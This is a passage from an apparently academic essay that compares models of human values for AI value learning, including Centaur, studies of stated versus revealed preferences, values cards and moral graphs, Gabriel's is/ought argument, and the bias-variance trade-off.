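The following design is the author's own proposal, which Sotala has not endorsed. It tests the claim that feelings about a concept carry its value by looking for a case where the value changes but the feeling does not.

Researchers recruit several hundred people and measure their feelings about a charity they have never heard of, using ratings and a task that does not rely on introspection. One group then plays a game for a week in which the charity's logo appears whenever they win a small prize. Another group reads a dry summary of evidence that the charity saves lives cheaply. A third reads something irrelevant. After the game ends and no more prizes are available, the researchers measure everyone's feelings again, and each person privately divides £20 between themselves and the charity.

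Suppose the game raises feelings by 1 point on a seven-point scale and donations by £2, compared with the third group. If values are learned feelings, the same relationship should hold in the group that read the summary. If that group's feelings rise by only 0.1 points, the model predicts that its donations will rise by about 20p, and a rise of £2 would be strong evidence against the model. The game group is needed to show that the measures can detect a change in feeling. If the game changes neither feelings nor donations, the experiment cannot test the model.

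Sotala could reply that the readers already had warm feelings about saving lives and applied them to the charity. But in his model feelings also spread to related concepts, as they did from the snake to the zoo, so the charity itself should have become more appealing. He could also reply that he claimed only that affect encodes the value function "at least partially". That weaker claim could still be true, but an AI that inferred people's values from a map of their feelings would have underestimated the rise in the readers' donations by a factor of ten.

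## Centaur: predicting choices without a theory

Sotala's model is an account of what values are, but it leads to few definite predictions. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a language model trained on the results of psychology experiments. Centaur gives a probability to every option in any experiment that someone can describe in words, but it contains no account of what people value. If it predicts people better than theories do, an engineer might reasonably ask why value learning needs a theory at all.

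### Training on ten million choices

Binz and colleagues first compiled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments include gambles, memory tests, learning tasks and games with slot machines. The team rewrote each experiment by hand as plain-text transcripts. Each transcript contains the instructions and a full record of one participant's session, such as which slot machine she played in each round and how many points she won.

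They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta, by continuing its training on the new transcripts. They left its roughly 70 billion parameters (the numbers that determine its output) unchanged and added about 100 million new ones. At each human choice in a transcript, the training adjusted the new parameters to make that choice more probable, given the text before it. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

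### Unseen people and unseen experiments

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did, so lower scores are better. A prediction scores 0.22 if the model gave the person's choice an 80% chance, and 1.61 if it gave that choice a 20% chance. The table converts the average scores back into probabilities, which are easier to read.

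| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Two-step task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Game with three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | none |

The specialised models are formulas that psychologists designed for particular kinds of experiment, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. The gap between 64% and 57% compounds with each choice, so over ten choices Centaur gives the person's actual sequence more than three times the probability that a specialised model does.

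The other rows test Centaur on experiments outside its training data. In the two-step task, a player chooses a spaceship, which affects the planet she reaches, and then looks for treasure there. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Psych-101 has games with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with three. It has no logic experiments, so there was no specialised model to adapt. Binz and colleagues tried six further experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur did better than Llama in all six, although in one the difference was small enough to be chance.

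These comparisons favour Centaur in one respect. Psychologists usually fit a specialised model to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues used one set of parameters for everybody. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this handicaps the specialised models. Centaur's predictions, by contrast, draw on everything the participant has done so far in the session.

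### What earlier choices give away

Some participants tend to repeat their previous choices and others to alternate, whatever the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. Centaur still beat the specialised models when they removed the task from the text, but it underperformed in other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

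Wei Liu and Nai Ding ran a similar test in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they deleted everything except the letters representing the participant's choices, it still beat them on two. When they replaced the instructions with one to always answer J, Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices.

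The test with the false instruction to always answer J is the least convincing of these. Centaur's task is to predict a person, and the transcript still showed someone who did not always answer J, so a good predictor should also have ignored the instruction. The result from giving Centaur only the letters is harder to dismiss, because letters alone contain no information about what the person was choosing between. But Centaur scored significantly better with the full text on all four tasks, so it does use the description of a task when it has one.

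Binz and colleagues' own checks support this. In one experiment on gambles and another on waiting for money, Centaur only matched the specialised models when it had to predict each choice without seeing the others. These are the experiments most like the Friday offer, and in them Centaur's lead depended on seeing the rest of the session. Some of that extra information may be about the person's tastes, such as how much she dislikes risk, but some may be about a habit of switching between the left and right keys, which helps predict her next choice but isn't evidence of her values.

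### Running without a person to follow

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than producing a whole sequence of choices like theirs. Suppose a player uses one slot machine for 55 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and uses another for the remaining 45. The rule "she will repeat her last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule generates those choices itself, it never switches machines. Namazova and colleagues therefore tested Centaur by feeding it its own earlier choices instead of a person's.

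In their first game, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end. Llama without fine-tuning was worse at predicting individual choices but switched more convincingly. This game is weaker evidence than the other two tests because its comparison data came from a standard learning formula, not from people. In one of those tests, Centaur had to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when the rule changed, and it made far more errors than people do.

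The remaining test used a game in which players know whether they have one free choice left or six. People with six choices left explore more, because they have time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same game because Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored the less familiar machine to a similar degree. The teams measured different things, and a model can match people's average earnings without matching how their choices change from round to round.

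This weakness matters for value learning. An AI forecasting how a woman would cope with a new job over a year would have no record of her choices in that year to correct its predictions. It would have to simulate her choices, and small errors in each one would carry over into the next.

### Prediction and explanation

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), the University of Bristol cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues object that nobody had put the model through severe tests, which it would probably fail if it did not work like a mind. They also found behaviour that no person could show. According to the news article *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and could be prompted to respond in a millisecond. Bowers compares it to a digital clock that shows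 the same time as an analogue one but works by an entirely different mechanism.

The digit test shows a failure of prediction as well. Centaur lacks the limits that shape human behaviour, so its predictions can be badly wrong where those limits matter and the training data do not show them. The test is therefore relevant even to someone who only wants forecasts of ordinary experiments and thinks, like Friedman with his billiard player, that a model's internal workings do not matter.

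In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to retrieve as time passes. They think a model like Centaur could reproduce data showing this as readily as real human data, as long as the data had some regularity. Sezener's model has a similar problem, since it could fit any life. However, once trained, Centaur is much less flexible than the method that produced it. In four economic games, it predicted people's choices 64% of the time but those of an artificial agent with matched statistics only 35% of the time. So Centaur is testable in that it makes definite predictions that can fail, but a failure does not show which idea about people was wrong, because Centaur contains no separate ideas to reject.

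*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), by the same team, adds that Centaur really performs one task rather than 160 different ones. It reads the beginning of a story about a person in an experiment and continues it. That seems a fair description, and it does not make the predictions any less useful. But it means that if the story is about a man who keeps failing to quit smoking, the most likely continuation is that he smokes again.

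Fine-tuning may also matter less than the main results suggest. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the two-step task without training them on it. Meta's Llama Maverick came within 0.028 of Centaur's fit to people's choices, a difference that was not statistically significant (p about 0.095), though this does not prove that the two are equally good and concerns a single task. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans better after fine-tuning, but Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without such training could also match human brain activity closely. Such a match is therefore weak evidence that Centaur works like a brain.

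### From a black box to a readable rule

Binz and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a finished theory. To show how it could help, they used an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, had rated each product good (1) or bad (0).

Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe how participants chose. It suggested that they picked the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, followed the best expert. The team turned this into a formula and compared it with Centaur on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so the formula missed much of what was predictable in people's choices.

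They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In one, product A had good ratings from the first and fourth experts, and product B from the second, third and fourth. The formula favours B by three ratings to two, but the participant chose A. Other misses had the same pattern, with people following a better expert against the majority. The team therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

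score = σ × (ratings weighted 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

With σ at 0.9, product A scores higher than product B, about 1.21 to 1.09. With σ at 0.5, B scores higher, 1.94 to 1.56. Anyone can read this formula, and it scored 71.7, as good as Centaur.

This is a sensible use for a model without a theory. Centaur showed how much of the behaviour was predictable and where to look for the missing part, while people supplied the idea. The result still needs checking on new participants, because the team revised the formula after looking at the choices it was meant to explain. The method also depends on Centaur predicting the people in question accurately. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 still draws heavily on Western, educated participants and contains little information about individual differences, such as age or personality. A rule found this way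 may describe the people psychologists usually study but not the autistic participants who ignore decoys.

### Predicting one person

A value learner needs to know about a particular person, and it might ask her what she wants instead of watching her choose. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches with 267 American adults. Each participant chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices of a similar kind. For each participant, one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices from the earlier choices alone, and another predicted them from the instructions alone.

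The copy with the past choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions was right 71% of the time. Claude was right 65% of the time with no information about the person, so either kind of information helped only moderately. Two past choices helped as much as the instructions if they came from hard questions or from questions like Allais's. Two choices from easy questions raised accuracy only to 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers easy questions the same way.

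People's trouble with writing instructions explains much of the gap. When Ellis and Huang had Claude write the instructions from a participant's 13 choices, a copy following those instructions was right 73% of the time. Participants also could not tell which approach suited them. Among those for whom one copy did better, 56% chose that copy to act for them, which is not significantly better than chance.

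Ellis and Huang also fitted a conventional model to each person's past choices. It was the noisily rational model, which combines expected utility with random errors, and risk aversion was the only taste it estimated. On simple gambles, it was right 75% of the time, statistically the same as Claude, so a language model was not needed to get these results.

Both copies were less accurate at predicting people whose choices were less consistent. For example, someone might prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under expected utility her preference should not change. About three quarters of the participants showed at least one of four possible inconsistencies of this general kind. Each additional inconsistency was associated with a drop in accuracy of about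 4 percentage points for the copy with instructions and about 2.6 points for the copy with past choices.

Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which show in their choices but are hard to put into words. Carelessness could be part of the explanation, since people who pick at random often contradict themselves and are hard to predict. But random picking should pull both copies towards 50% and narrow the gap between them, and the gap grew instead.

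### Which choices are mistakes

Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the participant chose. Suppose a participant writes "always take the higher average payout" but then takes the lower one because the higher one carries a small chance of winning nothing. The copy that followed her instructions is scored as wrong, whether she failed to act on what she wants or discovered at the moment of choice that she cares about safety more than she thought. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when what she states and what she does differ, for example because she is too focused on the present.

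Centaur has the same limitation on a larger scale, because its training rewards it for matching every human choice, good or bad. Binz and colleagues compared it with people on ten measures of behaviour and found that fine-tuning brought it closer to them on all ten, though not always significantly. The measures included how steeply people discount future rewards, which may be a real preference for the present, and optimism bias, which is an error in what people expect. The training does not distinguish between preferences and errors.

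More data of the same kind would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any set of values fits any behaviour, given the right assumptions about a person's errors. Better prediction can even make the problem worse in practice. An AI that predicts a smoker's next cigarette with 99% accuracy, and treats predicted choices as wishes, will hand it to him more reliably than a less accurate AI would.

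Developers would need to give a predictor like Centaur records of more than choices, such as whether a person knew the relevant facts, what she said she was trying to do and whether she would choose differently after seeing that two of her choices conflict. Researchers could collect the last of these by extending Ellis and Huang's experiment. They could show participants their own inconsistent choices and ask whether they want to change either, though some would probably keep both. They could then test the AI against the revised answers.

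Developers would also need a rule for cases where these records disagree. Without an explicit rule, the model's training determines which record counts for more. When Ellis and Huang's two copies made different predictions, the researchers gave both kinds of information to a single AI and checked which prediction it followed. Claude followed the one based on the written instructions 67% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think the difference may reflect how the two companies train their models. So two assistants with the same information about the same person would sometimes choose different gambles for her, even though nobody had decided whether her words or her choices should count for more.

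They would still have to make that decision if prediction improved. A predictor given both the choices and the Saturday remarks of the woman with the Friday offer could correctly forecast that she will take the $20 and that she will regret it, but those forecasts would give no reason to act on one judgement instead of the other.

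## Values as standards that people endorse

A model could meet all four requirements and still not show whether an AI should act on the woman's Friday choice or her Saturday regret. Some philosophers and alignment researchers conclude that the most important requirement is missing from the list: a model should capture what a person would endorse. In their view, her values are the standards she uses to judge her own choices, even when she fails to meet them.

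Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, turned this view into a procedure. About four in five papers in the field leave values undefined, but they follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and to be a place where they can talk intimately. Only the second criterion is a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes, while the opening hours matter only as a means to having dinner.

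### Drawing out a value

To make the definition usable, Klingefjord and colleagues ask people what they pay attention to when they choose. They define a value as a set of things that a person attends to together in a certain kind of choice, where she sees attending to them as part of living well. They write each set on a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of its items. The cards distinguish people who mean different things by the same word. One card about honesty lists a person's doubts about the claim she is making, while another lists bodily sensations that show whether she means what she says.

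People rarely describe their values in this way, so a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed participants. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose 10-year-old son spent all his time at the computer instead of doing homework, and a user asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. If a participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot might ask what good thing the rule protected. It might also ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it.

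One participant began by writing that abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself. She now tries to think of how others would feel and turns to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot summed this up in a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a faith she considers false. The chatbot answered that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone, and she accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians".

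The interview brought out a history that a vote on her slogan would have missed. But the card leaves out the limit she stated three times. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, since the study was meant to combine participants' values into guidance for a model that answers everybody.

### From cards to a moral graph

The second stage is to work out which values are wiser than others. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance the old one against something else.

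Two cards from the homework question show how this works. "Inspiring Discipline" lists role models, strategies for instilling discipline and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. "Igniting Curiosity" lists moments when someone's eyes light up and opportunities to guide them towards their passions. GPT-4 first states that both cards are about achievement and personal growth. It then explains that the second card clarifies that curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline alone. Finally, it writes a story whose narrator used to push through routines and felt exhausted, until a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research.

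Participants read the story and both cards, then say whether the narrator became wiser. If most say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from discipline to curiosity and label it with the context, "when motivation is an issue". The cards and arrows make up the moral graph. Participants did not agree on an arrow between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Someone who moved from one of these values to the other would be deciding that something else matters rather than understanding the same thing better.

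To find the winning value in each context, the researchers use PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. Each value passes part of its score to the values that people judged wiser. Suppose participants judged curiosity wiser than discipline, and a third value wiser than curiosity, with the same number of votes each time. A simple count of votes would tie curiosity and the third value. If each value passes on 85% of its score, a common setting, then discipline, curiosity and the third value score 1, 1.85 and 2.57, so the third wins. The third value gains support from people who compared only discipline and curiosity, which makes sense only if judgements of wisdom are transitive. The study found one small cycle of judgements, and the researchers ignored the judgements that formed it.

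### What 500 Americans thought of it

The participants matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. They took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, so arrows connected fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs. However, many pairs come from different questions, and nobody would need to compare them.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and 89% thought the result fair, but they describe the 89% figure in two ways. In one passage, participants saw their own value placed between a wiser and a less wise one, and 89% agreed that its position was fair. In another, 89% of those whose value ranked lower endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. The second claim is much stronger, because a person can accept the outcome of a fair vote and still think the losing side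 was right.

The researchers also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, on Pol.is, a platform where participants vote on one another's short statements. The interviews scored higher on every question about legitimacy, which is good evidence that people liked the process. It is weaker evidence about the outcome, because the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, and participants were judging a diagram rather than the advice a real girl would receive.

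In 60 of the conversations about abortion, a participant said she had had or considered one. The value these women expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method brings expert values to the top without anyone choosing the experts. However, only about 13 of the 60 women (22%) expressed that value, and the other 47 expressed 19 different ones.

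### Six requirements beside four

Klingefjord and colleagues set six requirements for an alignment target, meaning a set of data that developers can turn into a training objective for a model. The table compares each requirement with Sotala's four.

| Requirement | What it asks | Nearest of Sotala's four |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The values give definite guidance in particular situations | Testability, because vague guidance cannot turn out wrong |
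| Generalizable | The values carry over to situations nobody has discussed | Testability, because the transfer can fail |
| Scalable | The values get wiser as more people take part | None |
| Robust | Outsiders cannot easily sway the result | None |
| Legitimate | The people affected recognise and endorse the values | Individual variation, in part |
| Auditable | People can trace a model's answer back to the values behind it | Testability, in part |

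None of the six criteria corresponds to psychological realism or integration with other sciences. Legitimacy comes closest to realism, but people can recognise themselves in an inaccurate description. Auditability lets a critic trace a values card to the interview that produced it, but does not show whether the participant really holds the value. Legitimacy also protects individual variation only partly, because a participant can see her value in the graph and still have another value chosen over it, and the scalability criterion favours that kind of selection.

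In the only test of generalizability, participants saw cards from their own question mixed with cards from the other two, and picked those they thought would be wise to apply. They picked 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the others. The researchers conclude that the cards transfer well, but they had selected the cards for similarity to the participant's own value, which made transfer likely. And if a card about abortion fits a question about homework as well as a homework card does, the cards may be less specific to their contexts than the method assumes.

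### What "thick" adds

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) generalise the approach in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They repeat Zhi-Xuan's earlier objection that preferences leave out the reasons behind them, and they also criticise the newer practice of writing values down as plain text. For example, if a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful is consistent with supplying them, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving answers.

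A thick model of value adds a structure that limits what can count as a value and states how values relate to one another. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which determines what is a sentence but not what anyone should say. They describe four ways to build one:

- Restrict what values are about or how people express them, as the cards do.
- Tie each value or norm to real practice, so that a rule counts as a norm only if a community accepts it.
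- Check that it serves some basic purpose, as honesty does for many people in many situations.
- Accept a new value only as an improvement on an old one, as the arrows do.

If a user wished for "healthy living", an assistant with such a model would find out whether she cares about vitality and joy in movement or about her test results, rather than treat the wish as a target to optimise.

This grammar is less neutral than the comparison suggests. Edelman and colleagues exclude acquiring wealth, for example, because they see it as only a means to other ends. Schwartz counts power over resources as a value, and one of the people described in his questionnaire wants to be wealthy. If some people cherish wealth for its own sake, the format will drop one of their values or record it as something else. Asking people whether they want wealth only as a means would help, if they can tell.

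Evidence for thick models is still scarce, and Edelman and colleagues call the approach "still mostly theoretical". Their main worked example is the moral graph. They report that 89% of participants found both the process and the output fair, a broader claim than either description in the original study. They leave open whether values elicited this way can reliably guide an AI as users would want, and whether the method scales to larger and more diverse populations.

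### From is to ought

The case for adding endorsement to the four requirements rests on the distinction between facts and values, which Gabriel (2020) applies to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Studying what people do or believe cannot by itself establish what anyone ought to do, because people's actions and beliefs may be mistaken. So an AI cannot become ethical merely by learning from people's choices, however many it observes.

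Gabriel takes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone who has had a hard life with few opportunities may want very little, because she has adapted to her situation and expects nothing better. A model that meets all four requirements would describe her modest wishes correctly. It would fit what psychologists know about adaptation, and its predictions about her would come true. But an AI that then satisfied those wishes would leave her situation unchanged. *Naturalizing Ethics* (Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong, 2016) makes the general point by distinguishing reasons that motivate from reasons that justify. The belief that Santa Claus will bring coal to badly behaved children can motivate someone to behave well, but it cannot justify anything.

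This argument also applies to asking people what they endorse. If 89% of participants endorse a ranking, that is another fact about people, and the woman with the hard life might endorse her modest wishes too. Endorsement only shows which of the many things that move a person she herself gives authority to. The claim that her considered judgement should count for more than her impulses is a moral premise, which we cannot establish by interviewing people.

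Gabriel explicitly assumes that people are free and equal, and that they hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about how to live. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not persuade everyone else with evidence and argument, so building that theory into a powerful AI would impose it on those who disagreed. He therefore looks for fair principles that people endorse on reflection despite their disagreements. People can endorse the same principle for different reasons. For example, some support human rights because they think life is sacred, some because they see rights as a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have worked well at reducing harm.

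The Christian participant who rejected other religions would probably never agree with an atheist on what to tell the pregnant girl. Both might still accept that an AI should not press a religion on anyone, the Christian because she thinks faith must be freely chosen and the atheist because he thinks religion is false. The moral graph is meant to go further and identify a value that both would call wiser than their own.

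But agreement on principles can be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including justice and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Values cards could help by making people spell out what they look for when they call something fair. Principles that nearly everyone accepts also tend to leave most choices open. For example, a right not to be harmed has wide support but does not help an AI decide whether to take the $20.

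### An ideal for creatures like us

Facts about people cannot show what deserves weight, but they can rule out a moral ideal, because nobody can fairly demand the impossible. The philosopher Owen Flanagan gave psychology this limited role in his 1991 book *Varieties of Moral Personality*. His principle of minimal psychological realism, quoted in First Things' *The Complexities of Morality*, is that a moral ideal should prescribe only character, reasoning and behaviour that are "possible, or are perceived to be possible, for creatures like us". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, an ethical theory with a false picture of people is at a "serious competitive disadvantage".

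The reviewer in First Things doubts that such a weak principle is of much use, because hardly any moral teacher has thought his ideal impossible for everyone. He adds that Christianity arguably breaks the principle on purpose, since it teaches that people should be perfect and that nobody is. The principle probably does rule out very few moral theories.

Psychological realism matters more when an AI acts on a person's ideal. Suppose a smoker sincerely endorses never touching a cigarette again. An AI that assumed he would live up to this might see no harm in his keeping a packet in the kitchen for guests. One that knew how often he gives in when he is tired would suggest getting rid of it. Both accept his standard, but only the second has an accurate model of him, so even someone who thinks endorsement is what counts needs psychological realism.

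People also differ in what is possible for them. First Things reports that Flanagan rejected the idea of a single ideal moral personality, so he might have distrusted a procedure that picks one wisest value per context. The missing arrow between curiosity and family life fits his view better. The researchers also left out about 4% of conflicts because participants could not agree on a value that resolved them.

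### Can interviews meet the four requirements?

The first worry about realism is whether people report their values accurately. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the instructions that participants wrote predicted their choices slightly less well than their past choices did. Someone who thinks that people often fall short of their standards can accept this result. But Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria *used in choice*, so a card that lists things a person never considers must be wrong.

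Researchers could test this by measuring attention. They could give a participant a new request from a parent, along with a dozen covered facts about the child, and record which facts she uncovers before giving advice. If her card is about curiosity but she always looks at the school marks and never at the child's hobbies, the card describes someone she would like to be. The study did not check the cards against behaviour in this way, but the definition makes such a check possible, which is an advantage over Sezener's model.

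The researchers also did not repeat any interviews, so we don't know whether a second one would produce the same card, and there is reason to doubt it. The chatbot asked the Christian participant whether the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both. Royzman and colleagues found that students had dropped their real reasons for condemning the siblings because they felt that the interview required it. A chatbot that has to arrive at a card may put similar pressure on participants.

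A fair test would interview the same people a month later with a different language model and count how often the two cards match. It would also show each person a stranger's card and ask whether it expresses what they care about. If 70% said yes to the stranger's card, the 89.1% who felt represented would be much less impressive. The stories need a similar control because, as Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge, a convincing story might sway participants. GPT-4 could as easily write about a man who followed his curiosity for years, finished nothing and finally learned discipline. If participants judged him wiser too, the arrow would reflect the storytelling.

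The method may work poorly for some people. The chatbot asks for personal stories and sometimes which feelings stood out in them, which is hard for the one person in ten with alexithymia. When someone states a rule, the chatbot looks for the good behind it. If a person values keeping rules for its own sake, as some autistic people may, this replaces their value with a different one. Schwartz, by contrast, includes following rules among his 19 values. The study reports no results for neurodivergent people, and the researchers say they do not know how well the interviews would work in very different cultures, such as those of Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates.

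Better interviews could reduce many of these problems. An interviewer could accept a rule as a final answer, offer pictures or examples instead of questions about feelings, and let people correct a card weeks later. But someone who cannot follow a conversation at all will never produce a card, so people who know her well would have to describe what matters to her.

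## How the four requirements conflict

None of the eight cases meets all four requirements well. The table grades each case on each requirement as good, fair or poor. Two of the cases are bodies of findings, so the table grades the kind of model they support. The findings on neurodivergent people support a model of choice with separate settings for each person, and the findings on the brain support a model that puts everything a person values on one scale.

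| Case | Psychological realism | Individual variation | Testability | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational model | Poor: misses short-sightedness, decoys and Allais's choices | Fair: any tastes, but one kind of error | Good: definite predictions, many of them false | Fair: economists use it, but psychologists' findings contradict it |
| Sezener's reward programs | Fair: allows realistic accounts and absurd ones | Good: any program will do | Poor: fits any behaviour | Poor: uses no findings about people |
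| Schwartz's values and moral foundations | Fair: closer to what people report than to what they do | Fair: a score for each person, but only on listed values | Good: a predicted circle and tests of invariance | Fair: the two theories overlap, but psychologists dispute purity |
| Personal settings (neurodivergent people) | Good: includes known biases at each person's own strength | Good: covers every difference it has a setting for | Fair: needs many choices from each person | Fair: draws on psychology, but often on small studies |
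| Single value scale (brain signals) | Fair: signals track value, but simple rules also fit | Fair: any tastes, if the person can compare everything | Fair: narrow claims are testable, the broad one barely | Fair: links economics to neuroscience, but neuroscientists disagree |
| Sotala's learned feelings | Fair: wrong about less emotional people | Good: any concept can carry any feeling | Poor: few definite predictions | Fair: fits moral psychology, but leaves out sociology |
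| Centaur | Good: the best predictor of typical subjects | Poor: mostly Western subjects, little on individual differences | Fair: clear predictions, but a failure refutes no particular idea | Poor: contains no theory to connect with others |
| Endorsed standards (values cards) | Fair: people recognise their cards, but nobody has checked the cards against choices | Fair: uses people's own terms, but interviews exclude some people | Fair: tests are possible, but nobody has run them | Poor: not among its aims |

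These grades are rough judgements. The most debatable is Centaur's good grade for realism, since Centaur could recall 256 digits while people commonly manage about seven. The three cases graded good on individual variation are fair or poor on testability, and the two graded good on testability are fair on individual variation. No case is good on integration, often because the neighbouring sciences disagree with each other.

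### Fitting everyone and forbidding little

A model is testable because it rules things out. Sezener's model allows any reward program, so it fits every person and nothing a person does could refute it. Schwartz's theory allows only one of the 181,440 possible circular orders of its ten values, so data from any country could refute it, but it can't describe someone whose values form a different circle.

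Researchers could relax Schwartz's theory by letting each person have her own order of values. The theory would then fit everyone but predict nothing about the order of a stranger's values. Researchers could still test it on someone they had already studied, because the order they found in half of her answers should reappear in the other half. Ellis and Huang tested a model of risk-taking this way, fitting it to each participant's first 13 choices and checking it on 13 new ones. So a model can allow for individual differences and still be proved wrong about each person, provided it has few parameters and researchers keep back some choices for the test. This requires collecting more choices from everyone.

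### Few choices, many settings

The woman with ADHD who dislikes waiting needs a model with two settings, one for how steeply she discounts the future and one for how unpleasant she finds the wait. This model is truer than one with discounting alone, but an AI would have to estimate both settings from the same few choices. The truer model can therefore predict her next choice less well. Statisticians explain this by splitting a model's average squared error on new cases into three parts:

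expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

If we fit the same model to many samples of one person's behaviour, bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, and variance is how much the predictions differ from sample to sample. Noise is the variation in the person's behaviour that no model could predict.

Suppose a commuter would pay £10 on average for a taxi on dry days and £12 on wet days. Her daily answers vary around those averages with a variance of 16 (a standard deviation of £4). An AI asks her on two dry days and two wet days, then predicts her next answer. The true model has a separate value for each kind of weather. It has no bias, but each value is the average of only two answers, so its variance is 16/2 = 8. A false model assumes that weather makes no difference and averages all four answers. Its average estimate is £11, which is wrong by £1 in either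 weather, but its variance is 16/4 = 4.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather matters (true) | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Weather makes no difference (false) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 21 |

The false model predicts better until the AI has eight answers for each kind of weather, when the two models tie. With more answers, the true model predicts better. The result also depends on how much the weather changes what the commuter would pay. If the commuter would pay £16 on wet days, the false model's squared bias would be 9 and its total 29, so the true model would predict better even with four answers in total.

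If someone relies on the AI for years, the variance shrinks towards zero as answers accumulate, but the bias stays. An AI that kept the false model would undervalue the taxi on every wet day.

Researchers rarely know the truth, so they need a rule for deciding whether an extra setting is worth adding. The philosopher of science Samir Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, describes a common one, the Akaike score. It is the logarithm of the probability the fitted model gives the data, minus the number of estimated settings. An extra setting raises the score only if it makes the recorded choices more than 2.7 times as probable. With 13 choices, the probability of each choice has to rise by about 8% on average. With 1,000 choices, a rise of 0.1% is enough, so researchers can justify far more settings in a model of a whole population than in a model of one person.

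### Borrowing from other people

An AI with few answers from one person can also use findings about other people. If psychologists have found that people pay £2 more for a taxi in the rain, the AI can assume that figure for the commuter and use all four answers to estimate a single number. The estimate is unbiased and has a variance of 4, so the total error falls to 20, lower than with either of the other models.

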